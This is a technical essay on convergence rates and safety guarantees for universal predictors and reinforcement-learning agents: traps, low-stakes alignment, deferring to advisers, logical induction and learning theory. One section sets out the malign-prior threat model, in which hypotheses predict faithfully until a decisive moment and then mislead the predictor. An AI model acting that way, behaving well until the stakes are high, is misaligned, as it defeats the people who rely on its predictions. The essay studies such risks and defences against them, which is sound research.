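Lattimore and colleagues do get a finite guarantee by assuming that the true environment is one of N known candidates. Their agent, MERL (Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning), looks for a policy for which two remaining candidates predict values more than ε/4 apart. If it finds one, it follows the policy for a fixed number of steps and compares the reward with both predictions. At least one prediction must be noticeably wrong, and MERL drops a candidate once the evidence against it is strong enough. When no such policy remains, MERL can safely follow the best policy for any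 remaining candidate.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of steps on which MERL falls short by more than ε is at most of order

N / (ε² (1 − γ)³) · log²( N / (δ ε (1 − γ)) ),

where γ is the discount factor and we leave out smaller logarithmic factors. Looking ten times as far ahead multiplies the bound by at least 1,000. A lower bound in the same paper matches this one except for logarithmic factors, so no algorithm can do much better in general.

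The factor N is the main difference from prediction, and it makes acting much harder than predicting even when there are no traps. Suppose a safe has 1,024 possible codes of ten binary digits. Someone who predicts the digits one by one, seeing each after guessing it, makes at most ten mistakes. Opening the safe takes about 512 attempts on average, because a wrong code reveals only that this code is wrong. For the class of all environments with programs of up to L bits, N is roughly 2^L, whereas Solomonoff's bound grows in proportion to L.

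Some infinite classes also have a finite bound. Lattimore and his coauthors show that a class has one if it is *compact* under a suitable notion of distance. For every ε > 0, each environment in such a class is within ε of some member of a finite set, called an ε-cover. The size of the smallest ε-cover replaces N in the bound. For example, if a lever's unknown chance of paying out can be any number between 0 and 1, it is always within 0.1 of one of the five values 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

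For classes that aren't compact, there is in general no finite bound on the number of bad steps. Suppose the environment has a hidden bit sequence and gives the agent a point whenever its action matches the next bit. If the class contains every computable sequence, then for any deterministic agent and any number n, some sequence in the class makes the agent wrong on each of the first n steps, so no single number bounds the bad steps for every sequence.

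MERL's guarantee doesn't protect it from traps either. In the hallway, the two candidates disagree completely about what is behind the left door, so MERL immediately goes through one of the doors to find out. If it picks the trap, it learns which candidate is true and from then on does as well as it still can.

### Exploring until something breaks

*AIXIjs* (2017), a paper about a software demonstration of universal agents, warns that an agent in an uncertain environment with traps can be asymptotically optimal only if it explores so boldly that it eventually falls into them. The hallway is a simple example. If an agent waits forever, its error never goes to zero in at least one of the two cases, so an asymptotically optimal agent must eventually go through a door. Until it does, it sees the same thing in both cases, so its chance of choosing each door is the same in both. The chances for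 the two doors add up to one, so in at least one case the agent has a 50 percent or greater chance of ending in the trap. With equal weights on the two cases, the agent's expected value when it leaves is 0.5, less than the 0.6 from waiting.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), by Cohen, Catt and Hutter, gives a general theorem about agents that are asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Its "No Heaven Assumption" roughly rules out a true environment in which the agent can count on near-maximal rewards forever. Under this assumption, if the agent is strongly optimal, every conceivable event eventually either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent can no longer bring it about.

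The argument begins with lemmas showing that weakly and strongly optimal agents must "try everything" infinitely often. Suppose an agent stopped trying some course of action for good. There is a computable environment that looks exactly the same to this agent but gives much higher rewards to anyone who takes that course later on. The agent would fail there, as the deterministic agent did when it stopped pressing "down". If it were already getting nearly the maximum reward, there would be nothing much to discover, which is why the proof needs the No Heaven Assumption. (Cohen, Catt and Hutter say that their results hold for all existing asymptotically optimal agents even without it.)

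Now let the event be the agent's destruction. Suppose some course of action destroys the agent with a probability of at least 1 percent each time. The chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is then less than 1 in 20,000, and the chance of surviving infinitely many is zero. The only other outcome is that the agent loses the ability to bring about its own destruction, and in that case Cohen, Catt and Hutter call it incapacitated. (They grant that this would be an odd word for an agent that only plays chess and never had the ability.)

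The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI, because AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal. It can wait in the hallway for ever because it never has to do well in both cases. Leike and Hutter mention the opposite behaviour in BayesExp, an agent by Lattimore that alternates between ordinary Bayesian planning and phases of gathering as much information as possible. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal, but it has to explore even in ways it estimates are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. The theorem assumes that an agent can learn about dangers only by trying things itself, so it doesn't cover an agent that can also ask for help. The theorem is also a reason against using asymptotic optimality as the goal where traps are possible.

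### Universal agents in 2025 and 2026

AIXI models the environment and then plans. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) introduces AIQI, which directly predicts the total future reward that will follow each action, without modelling the environment. The paper proves that AIQI is strongly asymptotically ε-optimal, which means that its error eventually stays within a fixed tolerance ε but need not go to zero. The proof requires a "grain of truth" condition, which in general means that the agent's mixture gives positive weight to the truth.

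The same method of proof covers Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that predicts its own future behaviour instead of planning all of it. An earlier proof for Self-AIXI relied on assumptions that the 2026 paper calls ad hoc. The new results show that a universal agent doesn't need AIXI's full search through possible futures to come close to optimal in the limit. But the hallway is still as dangerous as before, because if such a guarantee covers both cases with ε = 0.1, the agent can't meet it by waiting for ever and has to risk a door.

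*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces the agent's sum of rewards with a general utility function over histories, including histories that end. This matters for ruin because universal mixtures assign some probability to the environment ceasing to produce percepts, which can be read as the agent's death, and a general utility function can specify how bad that would be. An optimal policy under the mixture still exists if the utility function is continuous, which for endless histories means roughly that events far enough in the future have little effect on utility. An agent that assigns very low utility to its own death may be more careful about dangers that are already likely under its mixture, but its caution still depends on the prior.

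## What an error at an unknown time can cost

Suppose a predictor makes at most 300 mistakes, at unknown times. If we use it for a million decisions and each mistake costs a dollar, we lose at most $300, or 0.03 percent of what is at stake. Now add one decision worth a million dollars. The bound allows a mistake on that decision too, even after a long run of correct predictions, so the possible loss rises to $1,000,299.

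Let c be the most that any single mistake can cost and B the bound on the number of mistakes. The total loss is then at most B · c, whatever the timing. To keep it within a share s of the total stake S, it is enough that

c ≤ s · S / B.

With B = 300, S = $1,000,000 and s = 1 percent, no mistake may cost more than about $33. That cost includes everything the mistake makes us lose later, so mistakes have to be reversible as well as cheap. A wrong step into a trap may lose only a dollar on the first day, but if it also loses a dollar on each of the next million days, c is about a million dollars.

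Discounting can break the condition even when each mistake costs little. Suppose the first reward is worth $1 and each later reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. All the rewards together are then worth $10, so a limit of 300 mistakes costing up to $1 each guarantees nothing, because it allows the whole $10 to be lost. With a factor of 0.9999, the total is $10,000, and 300 such mistakes cost at most 3 percent of it.

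### Low stakes as a research problem

Paul Christiano's *Low-Stakes Alignment* (2021) isolates this condition in order to split up the problem of making AI systems behave as intended. He calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. Formally, let U_t(y) be the expected utility if the system outputs y at step t and behaves as intended ever after. Let ρ be the largest possible difference between two outputs, and let k be the delay, in steps, before a system retrained on new data can replace the old one. The goal is to come within order

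ρ · k · √T

of the utility that a well-behaved system would achieve over T steps. If ρ is a dollar, k is 10 and T is a million, this is $10,000, or 1 percent of a million dollars. If a single decision can lose a million dollars, it is $10 billion and the guarantee is worthless.

The definition of U_t accounts for whether losses can be reversed. If one output lets a system seize resources permanently, ρ is large because perfect behaviour afterwards doesn't undo the loss. The definition also makes the total loss equal to the sum of the losses at each step, so Christiano can use regret bounds from online learning. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, has such a bound when the loss function is convex. Neural networks don't satisfy that condition, and he offers only informal reasons to expect a similar bound for them.

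He also warns that low stakes don't make a situation safe, because things could get worse in thousands of small steps that no human understands. The regret argument assumes that training penalizes each bad output, and if nobody can recognize the bad outputs, nothing stops them from continuing.

### When a hypothesis determines the moment

In the halting example, the mistake came when a program halted, and that timing was unrelated to how much was at stake. But a mixture over all programs also contains hypotheses that agree with the truth except when the stakes are highest.

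Suppose such a hypothesis starts with 1,000 times the weight of the true one. While the two make the same predictions, this ratio stays at 1,000, even for a billion steps. Then, at an important step, the next bit is certain to be a 1, but the misleading hypothesis gives a 1 a probability of only 1/4, so the mixture wrongly favours a 0. The ratio falls to 250, and further steps like this reduce it to about 63, 16, 4 and then 1. The mixture makes five mistakes before it favours a 1. In general, misleading hypotheses can cause at most about log₂(1/w) mistakes, where w is the prior weight of the *true* hypothesis, but these mistakes can all fall on the most important decisions.

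One hypothesis of this kind follows the true distribution until step n, then predicts the opposite. It takes about K(n) more bits to specify than the true distribution, so by itself it has too little weight to do much harm. But in 2016, Christiano gave a reason to think that some misleading hypotheses might have more weight than the true distribution.

His argument starts from the fact that some short programs simulate whole universes. Intelligent beings might evolve in some of these universes and gain control of large resources. They might work out that people elsewhere base important decisions on the universal semimeasure, and want to influence those decisions. As Mark Xu explains in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), they would then have an incentive to alter their own simulations to change the predictions. They could reproduce the data a predictor has seen so far, then depart from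 the true data just after a decisive moment.

The weight of this hypothesis depends on the length of its program. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, calls the simulators' universe Adversaria and the predictor's Predictoria. The true hypothesis has to specify Predictoria and the place in it where the data come from, such as a sensor on one robot on one planet. The rival has to specify Adversaria and one of the simulations run there. But the simulators would only simulate places where someone makes important decisions, so specifying one of their simulations can take fewer bits. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose both universes take the same number of bits to describe, and specifying the data's source takes another 300 bits in the true hypothesis and 250 in the rival. The rival would then have 2^50 times the weight of the true hypothesis.

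Wyeth used to reject the argument, and now thinks it has no obvious logical flaw. Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that it runs on a computer inside the world it predicts, so it may assign too low a probability to its data coming from a robot's sensor. But he lists many conditions Adversaria would have to meet. It would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, and have enough computing power for the simulations. Its inhabitants would also have to care about other universes, and perhaps coordinate with rival simulators they can hardly reason about. He guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

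He also points out that interventions must come at moments with short descriptions, which eventually become rare because there are few short descriptions. After enough of these moments pass without an intervention, a predictor should learn that it isn't in that kind of simulation. But as with the jumps at simple step numbers on the all-zeros sequence, Kolmogorov complexity grows so slowly that the possibility of intervention could influence predictions for many years.

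The blogger nostalgebraist raises another doubt in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*. To control the prior, the simulators must understand it using far less computation than it takes to run it, and it isn't clear that they can. A reply to the post says that such gaps in computation are common, because different algorithms often solve the same problem with very different efficiency.

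A commenter on Wyeth's post defended a version of Solomonoff induction restricted to programs of limited length and running time, arguing that its total prediction error is still bounded. Another replied that a program with goals could predict well for as long as it chose before making one false prediction, and said they might pay $400 for a post explaining why error bounds rule this out. The second commenter seems right about the bound, because the bound counts mistakes without regard to how much harm each one does. Whether any such program has enough weight to matter depends on program lengths that nobody can compute.

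### Deferring when the leading hypotheses disagree

Asking for help can restore the low-stakes condition. If a learner asks an adviser whenever a serious mistake is possible, it asks a question where it might otherwise have made the mistake. A bound on the number of questions is then enough, even if nobody knows when the learner will ask them.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applies this idea to a learner that imitates a demonstrator. The learner keeps weights on models of how the demonstrator acts. At each step, it selects every model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all the models ranked above it. It then takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives that action. These minimums can add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the learner lets the demonstrator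 act.

Suppose one top model gives actions A and B probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The learner takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability of 0.1. If a misleading model suddenly gives B a probability of 1 while the true model gives A a probability of 1, both lower probabilities are zero and the learner is sure to ask. The demonstrator's answer then eliminates the misleading model.

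The theorem assumes that the demonstrator's true policy is one of a countable set of models and has some prior weight w. It doesn't assume that the environment is free of traps or ever restarts. If θ_t is the probability of asking at step t and |A| is the number of actions, then

E[ Σ θ_t³ ] ≤ |A| · α^(−3) · (24/w + 12), summing over all t.

Because the bound is on the cubes of the query probabilities, the learner may keep asking questions forever, but less and less often. The expected number of questions in T steps can grow no faster than T^(2/3). With probability at least 1 − α/w, the true policy stays among the top models for the learner's whole lifetime. In that case, from the first step on, the learner never gives an action of its own more probability than the demonstrator would, so it never takes an action that the demonstrator would never take.

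The guarantee is much weaker for actions and events that are merely unlikely. Cohen and colleagues prove that an event stays unlikely under the imitator if it is unlikely enough under the demonstrator. But with w = 0.01, α = 0.0001, two actions and 1,000 steps, the bound falls below one only if the demonstrator's chance of causing the event is below about 10^(−7,300,000).

The learner can do far better than the theorem guarantees. In a toy example, it learns to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, who quit if the choices clearly stop matching their tastes. It has 531,441 models and 17 possible actions. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, with about 12,300 steps per run requiring a recommendation, it asked an average of 487 times per run and no client quit. If the models start with equal weights, the bound on the sum of cubes is about 2 × 10^50. Cohen and colleagues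 say they don't know whether a better bound is possible.

Some of the increase over Solomonoff's log(1/w) is unavoidable. A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), the forum post that presented the paper, described N equally weighted models, of which one is right and each of the others might predict a catastrophe at a different time. An ordinary mixture can ignore a prediction that only one model makes, but a learner that has to check each such prediction in case it is true needs about N queries, which is 1/w instead of log(1/w).

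Another commenter sketched a way to ask less often. Suppose we know that the misleading hypotheses have a combined prior weight of at most ε and the true one has a weight of at least δ. When there are only two possible predictions and no hypothesis involves chance, the learner can follow the heavier side whenever it leads by more than ε, since the misleading hypotheses can't account for the lead. It asks only when the two sides are closer than that and both still have support. At first, each question eliminates about half of the remaining weight. Later, each eliminates at least one hypothesis of weight δ or more. The total is roughly

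log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ.

With ε = 2^(−90) and δ = 2^(−100), that is about 1,100 questions. But a participant in the discussion thought that ε/δ could well be 2^100 or more, which would make the method useless. A co-author of the paper was more hopeful, partly because many hypotheses might mislead the learner at the same important moments, so one question would eliminate many of them. The participant replied that competent simulators would avoid moments that many others had chosen, because the learner is likely to ask then. They also discussed whether asking is always safe, since many systems might stop to wait for advice at the same time.

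### An agent that assumes the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) studies an agent that, unlike an imitator, has a goal of its own. It seeks reward, and it can let a mentor choose its action. The agent collects its most probable models of the world until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β, such as 0.95, and follows the policy with the highest worst-case value across these models. It lets the mentor act when the mentor seems likely enough to do better, or when every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

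In the hallway with two doors, either door might lead to the trap, so both have a worst-case value of zero and the agent prefers to wait. If it thinks the mentor may know the right door, it sometimes lets the mentor choose. Once the mentor has led it into the good room, it can earn a point per step on its own.

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true environment μ is among the agent's models, that the mentor's policy is among its models of the mentor, and that the rewards it actually receives never fall below some positive number. For an event E, let μ_E be the model that matches μ until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. If the agent's class includes every model within some limit on computing time and memory, and checking for E is easy enough to fit within that limit, then

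P( the agent is ever the first to cause E ) ≤ (1 − β) / w(μ_E),

where w(μ_E) is the prior weight of μ_E. If this weight is one in a million and β is 1 − 10^(−8), the chance is at most 1 percent over the agent's whole lifetime.

As with the dogmatic prior, no evidence can lower the weight of μ_E relative to μ until E happens. Here this makes the agent avoid unprecedented events, even if nobody has told it they are bad. The protection ends once the mentor has caused the event, so we have to trust the mentor not to cause a catastrophe. The other results are limit guarantees. The agent's value eventually comes close to or exceeds the mentor's, and its probability of asking goes to zero, at no stated rate. Cohen and Hutter say they would have preferred finite bounds but know of none for performance in general environments.

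### A regret bound despite traps

Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) does obtain a finite bound, by assuming more about both the environment and the adviser. The agent knows that the environment is one of N candidates, each with finitely many states and actions and each paired with a hypothesis about how the adviser behaves. The adviser must never enter a trap and must take an optimal action with probability greater than some ε > 0 in every state.

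The agent uses a form of Thompson sampling. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action under every candidate the agent hasn't discarded. If so, it treats the action as safe. Otherwise it delegates the choice.

In the hallway, the agent delegates until the adviser goes through a door. With ε = 0.01, this takes fewer than 100 requests on average, and the agent loses 0.4 points on each. The adviser's choice shows which door is safe. Without the adviser, the agent could have learned this only by risking the trap.

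An agent with discount factor γ effectively looks 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. For γ close enough to 1, Kosoy bounds the agent's regret by order (1 − γ)^(−3/4) and shows that, with high probability, the number of delegations is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, an agent with a horizon of 100 million steps loses about a million points, or 1 percent of the maximum, and delegates about 100 times. This regret includes the full loss from falling into a trap. The agent has to know γ in advance because its settings depend on it. The constant in the regret bound grows slightly faster than N^1.5, where N is the number of candidate programs, so with 2^100 programs the horizon would have to be astronomically long before the bound guaranteed anything.

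## Why general convergence rates cannot be had

The finite bounds for agents mostly come from narrowing the class of environments, for example to N known candidates. Solomonoff induction and logical induction cover infinitely many cases. For classes this broad, several arguments rule out certain kinds of convergence rate, but each depends on its own assumptions and leaves other kinds possible.

### A rate for every sentence would sort theorems from refutable claims

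A commenter in the 2017 thread, whom Kosoy addressed as Alex, argued that no algorithm can tell us how long to run a logical inductor to learn a sentence's eventual probability to a given precision. Suppose an algorithm could compute, for any sentence, a day after which its price stays within 1/4 of its limit. We could then run the inductor up to that day and look at the price. A provable sentence has a limit of $1, so it would cost at least 75 cents, while a refutable sentence would cost at most 25 cents. By drawing the line at 50 cents, we could accept every provable sentence and reject every refutable one. (Sentences that are neither could end up on either side.)

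If a consistent theory can reason about computer programs, no algorithm can accept or reject every sentence so that all provable sentences are accepted and all refutable ones are rejected. Suppose an algorithm S could. We can write a program d that runs S on the sentence "d outputs 1", then outputs 0 if S accepts the sentence and 1 if S rejects it. A standard construction lets d refer to its own code. If d outputs 1, the theory can prove this by tracing the run, so S has rejected a provable sentence. If d outputs 0, the theory can refute the sentence, so S has accepted a refutable one.

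The published version of the argument, by Garrabrant and colleagues, assumes a computable waiting time only for provable sentences. Let f be a computable function such that, if φ is provable, its price stays above 1 − ε after day f(φ, ε). To find out whether φ is provable, we search in parallel for a proof of φ and for a tolerance ε and a day n later than f(φ, ε) on which the price is at most 1 − ε. If φ is provable, only the first search succeeds. If it isn't, the limit of its price is below $1, as the paper proves for every logical inductor, so the second search succeeds. We could therefore decide, for any sentence, whether it is provable, which Turing's and Gödel's results rule out.

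The theorem on timely learning can't have a computable waiting time that works for every list of theorems either. A program may list the same theorem every day, so such a waiting time would also work for individual theorems.

Alex's argument uses only the facts that an algorithm can compute the prices and that they approach $1 for provable sentences and $0 for refutable ones. It therefore applies equally to a reasoner who prices every sentence at $0 until she finds a proof, and a cleverer trading scheme cannot avoid it.

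But narrower sets of sentences can have computable waiting times. For example, the deductive process eventually settles every sentence of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7", and we can find out when by running it. We could change LIA so that it prices every sentence at $1 or $0 from the day the process settles it. It would still be a logical inductor, because traders gain nothing by trading shares at their settled value. We could then compute a waiting time for each digit of π. We can't do this for an arbitrary sentence, because we don't know whether it will ever be proved or refuted.

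Alex compared logical induction to a randomized algorithm that is right only slightly more than half the time. Each run may be fast, and a majority vote over enough runs is reliable, but if the margin is 2^(−1000), the vote takes about 2^2000 runs. An efficient version of logical induction might likewise compute each day's prices quickly but need too many days for them to get close to their limits. Alex accepted that the 2016 paper has other ways to judge prices before then, but the theorems behind them also hold only "eventually".

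### Traders with the answers built in

There is also no day after which every trader is limited to multiplying its wealth by at most, say, 1.01, as the commenter who had defended the pointwise guarantees explained. After any given day, there will be another on which the inductor assigns a very low price to some true sentence, and some trader with that sentence written into its program can profit by buying it.

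Here is one way to construct such a sentence. For a late day n, take a thousand sentences, where the ith is "on day n, number i is the cheapest of these thousand sentences", with ties going to the lower number. Exactly one of them is true. If n is large enough for the inductor to have learned this, the prices add up to about a dollar, so the cheapest sentence, which is the true one, costs at most about a tenth of a cent. A trader with that sentence's number built in can spend 90 cents on about 900 shares of it, which will be worth about $900 once the deductive process has worked out that day's prices. The trader acts on a single day and stores only one number, so it runs in polynomial time.

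This rules out a single limit on gains for all traders, but not one that depends on the trader, as LIA's does. Such a limit must grow with the length of the trader's program, because about m extra bits are enough to choose one sentence out of 2^m, which lets a trader multiply its money by about 2^m. If LIA weighted traders by program length L, its bound of 3 · 2^(L+b) would also rise by a factor of 2^m for every m extra bits. No inductor with computable prices could have a bound that grows much more slowly.

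### When feedback takes ever longer

A trader may have to wait a very long time for a proof. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, show how such delays can affect regret. They wanted to predict the results of computations too large to run, using the results of smaller ones. The right probabilities are unclear in that problem, so they mostly studied random outcomes instead.

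In the main example, a forecaster predicts one coin toss once, the next toss ten times, the next a hundred times, and so on. It sees how a coin landed only after making all its predictions about that coin. The coins are fair, so the best forecast is always 50 percent, which has a squared error of 0.25 every time. Two gamblers compete with the forecaster, one always certain of heads and the other always certain of tails.

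After four coins, there have been 1,111 predictions and the forecaster's total error is about 278. If the fourth coin landed heads, the gambler on heads was right about it 1,000 times, so its total error is at most 111. The same is true of the gambler on tails if the coin landed tails. Either way, one gambler's total error is lower than the forecaster's by at least 15 percent of the number of predictions, and this happens again after every later coin. So the average regret of the best possible forecaster doesn't go to zero. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor show that no other forecaster's does either, because such a forecaster would have to keep guessing fair coins correctly.

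We could give later predictions less weight, so that each coin counts about equally. These weights work here but fail if the forecaster has to predict the kth coin 10^(10^k) times. The three authors say that choosing new weights for every environment would be much like writing the best forecaster into the program. They expect similar trouble with real computations, for example if larger physics simulations contain more and more copies of the same chaotic subsystem.

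The example depends on a large share of the feedback being missing. When the forecaster finishes predicting a coin, it still hasn't seen roughly nine tenths of the outcomes so far. If the outcome of prediction t instead arrived at step t + √t, the delays would still grow without limit, but the missing share would shrink to zero, and the average regret could too. *Multi-Agent Online Optimization with Delays* (2020) shows how a single learner can adapt its learning rate to unbounded delays by counting the feedback it is still waiting for.

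A forecaster can still converge to the right probabilities in the coin environment. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor give an algorithm, EvOp, that compares forecasters on one prediction at a time and waits for the outcome before it starts the next test. A gambler gets only one bet per coin, so it can't make up for its losses with a thousand correct guesses about the same toss. If some forecaster on EvOp's list always gives the best possible predictions, and every outcome eventually arrives, EvOp's predictions converge to that forecaster's with probability one.

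The tests are rare, so convergence is very slow. In the coin environment, 20 tests take more than 10^18 steps. For a finite list of forecasters, the convergence time can be bounded. Let g(t) be a step by which the outcome of prediction t is known, and h(t) a step before which the forecasters disagree again after step t. The bound for a failure probability of at most p comes from starting at 1 and applying g and then h, a number of times proportional to log(1/p). With g(t) = 2^t and h(t) = t + 2, the first four rounds yield 4, then 18, then 262,146, then a number with almost 79,000 digits. The paper says that calling these bounds weak "is an understatement". If the outcomes are the outputs of arbitrary programs, there is no bound, because some programs never produce an output.

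### Hypotheses that first differ late

Kosoy argued that convergence can't be uniform because two models may make the same predictions until some late step, and nobody can tell them apart before then, even with unlimited computing power. This limitation doesn't depend on computability or delays. She noted that human brains have it too, since we take longer to notice a complex pattern than a simple one.

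As with Lin's ravens, this rules out a uniform waiting time if the class contains pairs of hypotheses that first differ arbitrarily late. The class of all computable sequences contains such pairs, since it includes "zeros forever" and, for every T, "zeros until step T, then ones".

Kosoy concluded that the speed of convergence should depend on the prior probability of the right hypothesis. The total error in Solomonoff induction does depend on it, but the waiting time can be enormous even when the right hypothesis has a high prior probability, as in the halting example. To get a rate, we need to assume, as statisticians often do, that later data will resemble earlier data.

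### Rates for independent examples

Suppose a learner sees labelled examples drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and a program of k bits determines the labels. Fewer than 2^(k+1) programs have at most k bits. A rule that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of the distribution fits n examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^n. It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the shortest rule that fits all the examples has an error of at most

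( (k + 1) · ln 2 + ln(1/δ) ) / n.

With k = 1,000, a million examples and δ = 0.001, the error is at most about 0.07 percent. The rate depends on k but not on the distribution, and it covers every computable rule. Finding the shortest rule is uncomputable in general, so the bound concerns only how much data is needed. The argument from late differences doesn't apply here, because a rule that will often be wrong later is just as likely to be wrong on the first example.

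Without a limit on the complexity of the true rule, even independent examples don't guarantee a rate. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) cites a theorem from a 1996 book by Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi. Some learners' expected error goes to zero whatever the true rule is. But for any learner and any function R(n) that tends to zero, however slowly, there is a case in which the learner's expected error after n examples is at least R(n) for infinitely many n.

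To see why, suppose we label the whole numbers by tossing coins and then draw examples from a very spread-out distribution. A learner can only guess the labels of numbers it hasn't seen, so it gets half of them wrong on average. If each number i from 2 upward has a probability proportional to 1/(i · log² i), the unseen numbers after n examples have a total probability of order 1/log n. The expected error falls no faster than that, and a more spread-out distribution makes it fall more slowly still. (With more work, one can find a single labelling that is this bad for infinitely many n.)

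Bousquet and colleagues study which rates are possible if the constants may depend on the case. A class of rules is learnable at rate R if there is a learner such that, for every distribution P consistent with the class,

∃C, c > 0 ∀n: expected error after n examples ≤ C · R(c·n).

They prove that any class of at least three rules falls into one of three groups: its best rate is e^(−n), its best rate is 1/n, or its convergence can be arbitrarily slow. Every finite class has the exponential rate. The class of thresholds "yes from t upward" also has the exponential rate if t and the data are whole numbers, but its best rate is 1/n if they can be any real numbers. For the class of all rules, convergence can be arbitrarily slow.

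A game determines whether a class has the exponential rate. In each round, an opponent names a point, the learner guesses its label, and the opponent declares the guess wrong. The labels so far must always fit some rule in the class. The class has the exponential rate if the opponent can't keep playing forever. With whole-number thresholds, for example, the learner can guess "no" until the opponent declares it wrong about some number x. The threshold is then at most x, and by halving the range each time, the learner makes only about log₂ x more mistakes, or about 20 if x is a million. The opponent can choose any x, so the number of mistakes is always finite, but the learner can't know a limit on it in advance.

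A harder version of the game separates the rate 1/n from arbitrarily slow convergence. The opponent names one point, then two, then three and so on, and the learner chooses any labels for each batch. If the opponent can choose batches so that some rule always fits the learner's labels, convergence can be arbitrarily slow.

A learner's error can fall exponentially in every case even though no single number of examples is enough for all cases. In one of Bousquet and colleagues' examples, there are separate sets of 1, 2, 3 and more items. Each rule answers "yes" to some items in one of these sets and "no" to everything else. The first "yes" shows the learner which set matters and leaves only finitely many possible rules, so its error falls exponentially from then on. But if that set has a billion items, the learner can learn very little from a thousand examples. The theorem guarantees an exponential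 curve but doesn't give its constants, so a learner can't work out how many examples it needs unless it knows which case it is in.

The class of all computable rules is in the arbitrarily slow group. This does not contradict the bound for programs of k bits, which applies only when a program gives exactly the right labels. Bousquet and colleagues also count a distribution as consistent with a class if rules in the class can come arbitrarily close to its labels without matching them exactly. Computable rules can do this even for coin-toss labels, by storing more and more of them.

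The rate depends on the learning method as well as the class. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2024) studies learners that pick any rule with the fewest errors on the examples, and finds that they have four possible rates, the three above and log(n)/n. Bousquet and colleagues show that for some classes a well-designed learner has an exponential rate, while a learner that only minimizes errors on the examples can be arbitrarily slow.

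### An excuse or an indictment

Kosoy argued that logical induction should not be faulted for lacking uniform convergence, because no method can have it. She agreed that researchers should work on convergence rates but said that one paper cannot cover everything. A classic paper by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins on when the opinions of different Bayesians merge also gives no convergence rates, and she pointed out that it has more than 500 citations.

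She also compared LIA's list of traders to structural risk minimization, a statistical method that chooses a rule from a sequence of larger and larger classes. Its error bound depends on how far along the sequence the right rule first appears. Any list of hypotheses can be turned into such a sequence, so in her view LIA's order is no more arbitrary than the order of those classes.

Rob, posting as IAFF User 240, replied that the order in structural risk minimization has a special role. The usual order is by VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that a class can label in every possible way. This number appears in the formula for the error the method is designed to minimize, which gives a mathematical reason to prefer simpler classes. Kosoy answered that the order still reflects what we expect of the world. When we fit a polynomial of unknown degree, starting with low degrees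 works well because most functions we encounter are fairly smooth.

Rob thought the impossibility counted against the framework. The 2016 paper had introduced efficient traders and the goal of not being exploitable by them, so these ideas were as open to criticism as anything else in it. He argued that a framework that allows only weak theorems and rules out the most obvious improvement may address the philosophical problem at the wrong level of "resolution".

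Kosoy's defence succeeds against the demand for a single convergence rate that holds for all sentences or all computable sequences. Neither Alex's argument nor her own depends on traders, so no other framework could meet this demand without covering fewer cases. The results about built-in answers and delayed feedback, by contrast, concern particular ways of measuring success. Some guarantees become possible again if we let the bound on winnings depend on the trader, or test forecasters on one outcome at a time, as EvOp does.

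The work on universal learning supports Rob's view that the choice of question matters. Bousquet and colleagues let the constants depend on the case, which allowed them to sort every class of rules into three groups and describe how to tell which group a class belongs to. The 2016 paper has no comparable classification of lists of sentences. The impossibility theorems don't explain this gap, because they rule out a computable waiting time for all sentences together, but not for the digits of π or for claims that the deductive process has already shown to be mutually exclusive.

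## Whether a guarantee about the limit can guide a finite reasoner

Rob's complaint about logical induction is an instance of a more general objection:

1. Every actual reasoner stops at some finite time.
2. A pure limit guarantee is compatible with any behaviour up to that time.
3. If a guarantee is compatible with any behaviour up to some time, it gives us no reason to trust the reasoner before then.
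4. So a pure limit guarantee gives us no reason to trust any actual reasoner.

A "pure" guarantee is one without a rate or a stated bound. Philosophers were arguing about such guarantees long before logical induction, because a well-known defence of learning from experience relies on one.

### Reichenbach's rule and its rivals

In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that no reasoning supports our belief that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* presents his argument as a dilemma. Pure logic can't establish the belief, because we can imagine nature changing. An argument from experience can't establish it either, because it would assume what it is supposed to prove.

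Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, argued that induction can be worth using even if we can't show that it is reliable. Suppose we keep drawing balls from an urn, putting each one back, and m of the first n are red. His rule is to estimate the long-run proportion of red balls as m/n. If the proportion has a limit, these estimates approach it, by the definition of a limit. If it has no limit, no rule can find one. Reichenbach concluded that we have nothing to lose by using the rule.

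His guarantee is a pure limit guarantee, since an arbitrary sequence can begin with a million red balls and still have a long-run proportion of 30 percent. The trouble is that infinitely many other rules have the same guarantee. One of them pretends that we had already drawn a million balls, 90 percent of them red:

estimate = (m + 900,000) / (n + 1,000,000).

| Balls drawn | Red | Reichenbach's estimate | The rival's estimate |
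|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 89.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 300,000 | 30% | 60% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 300,000,000 | 30% | 30.06% |

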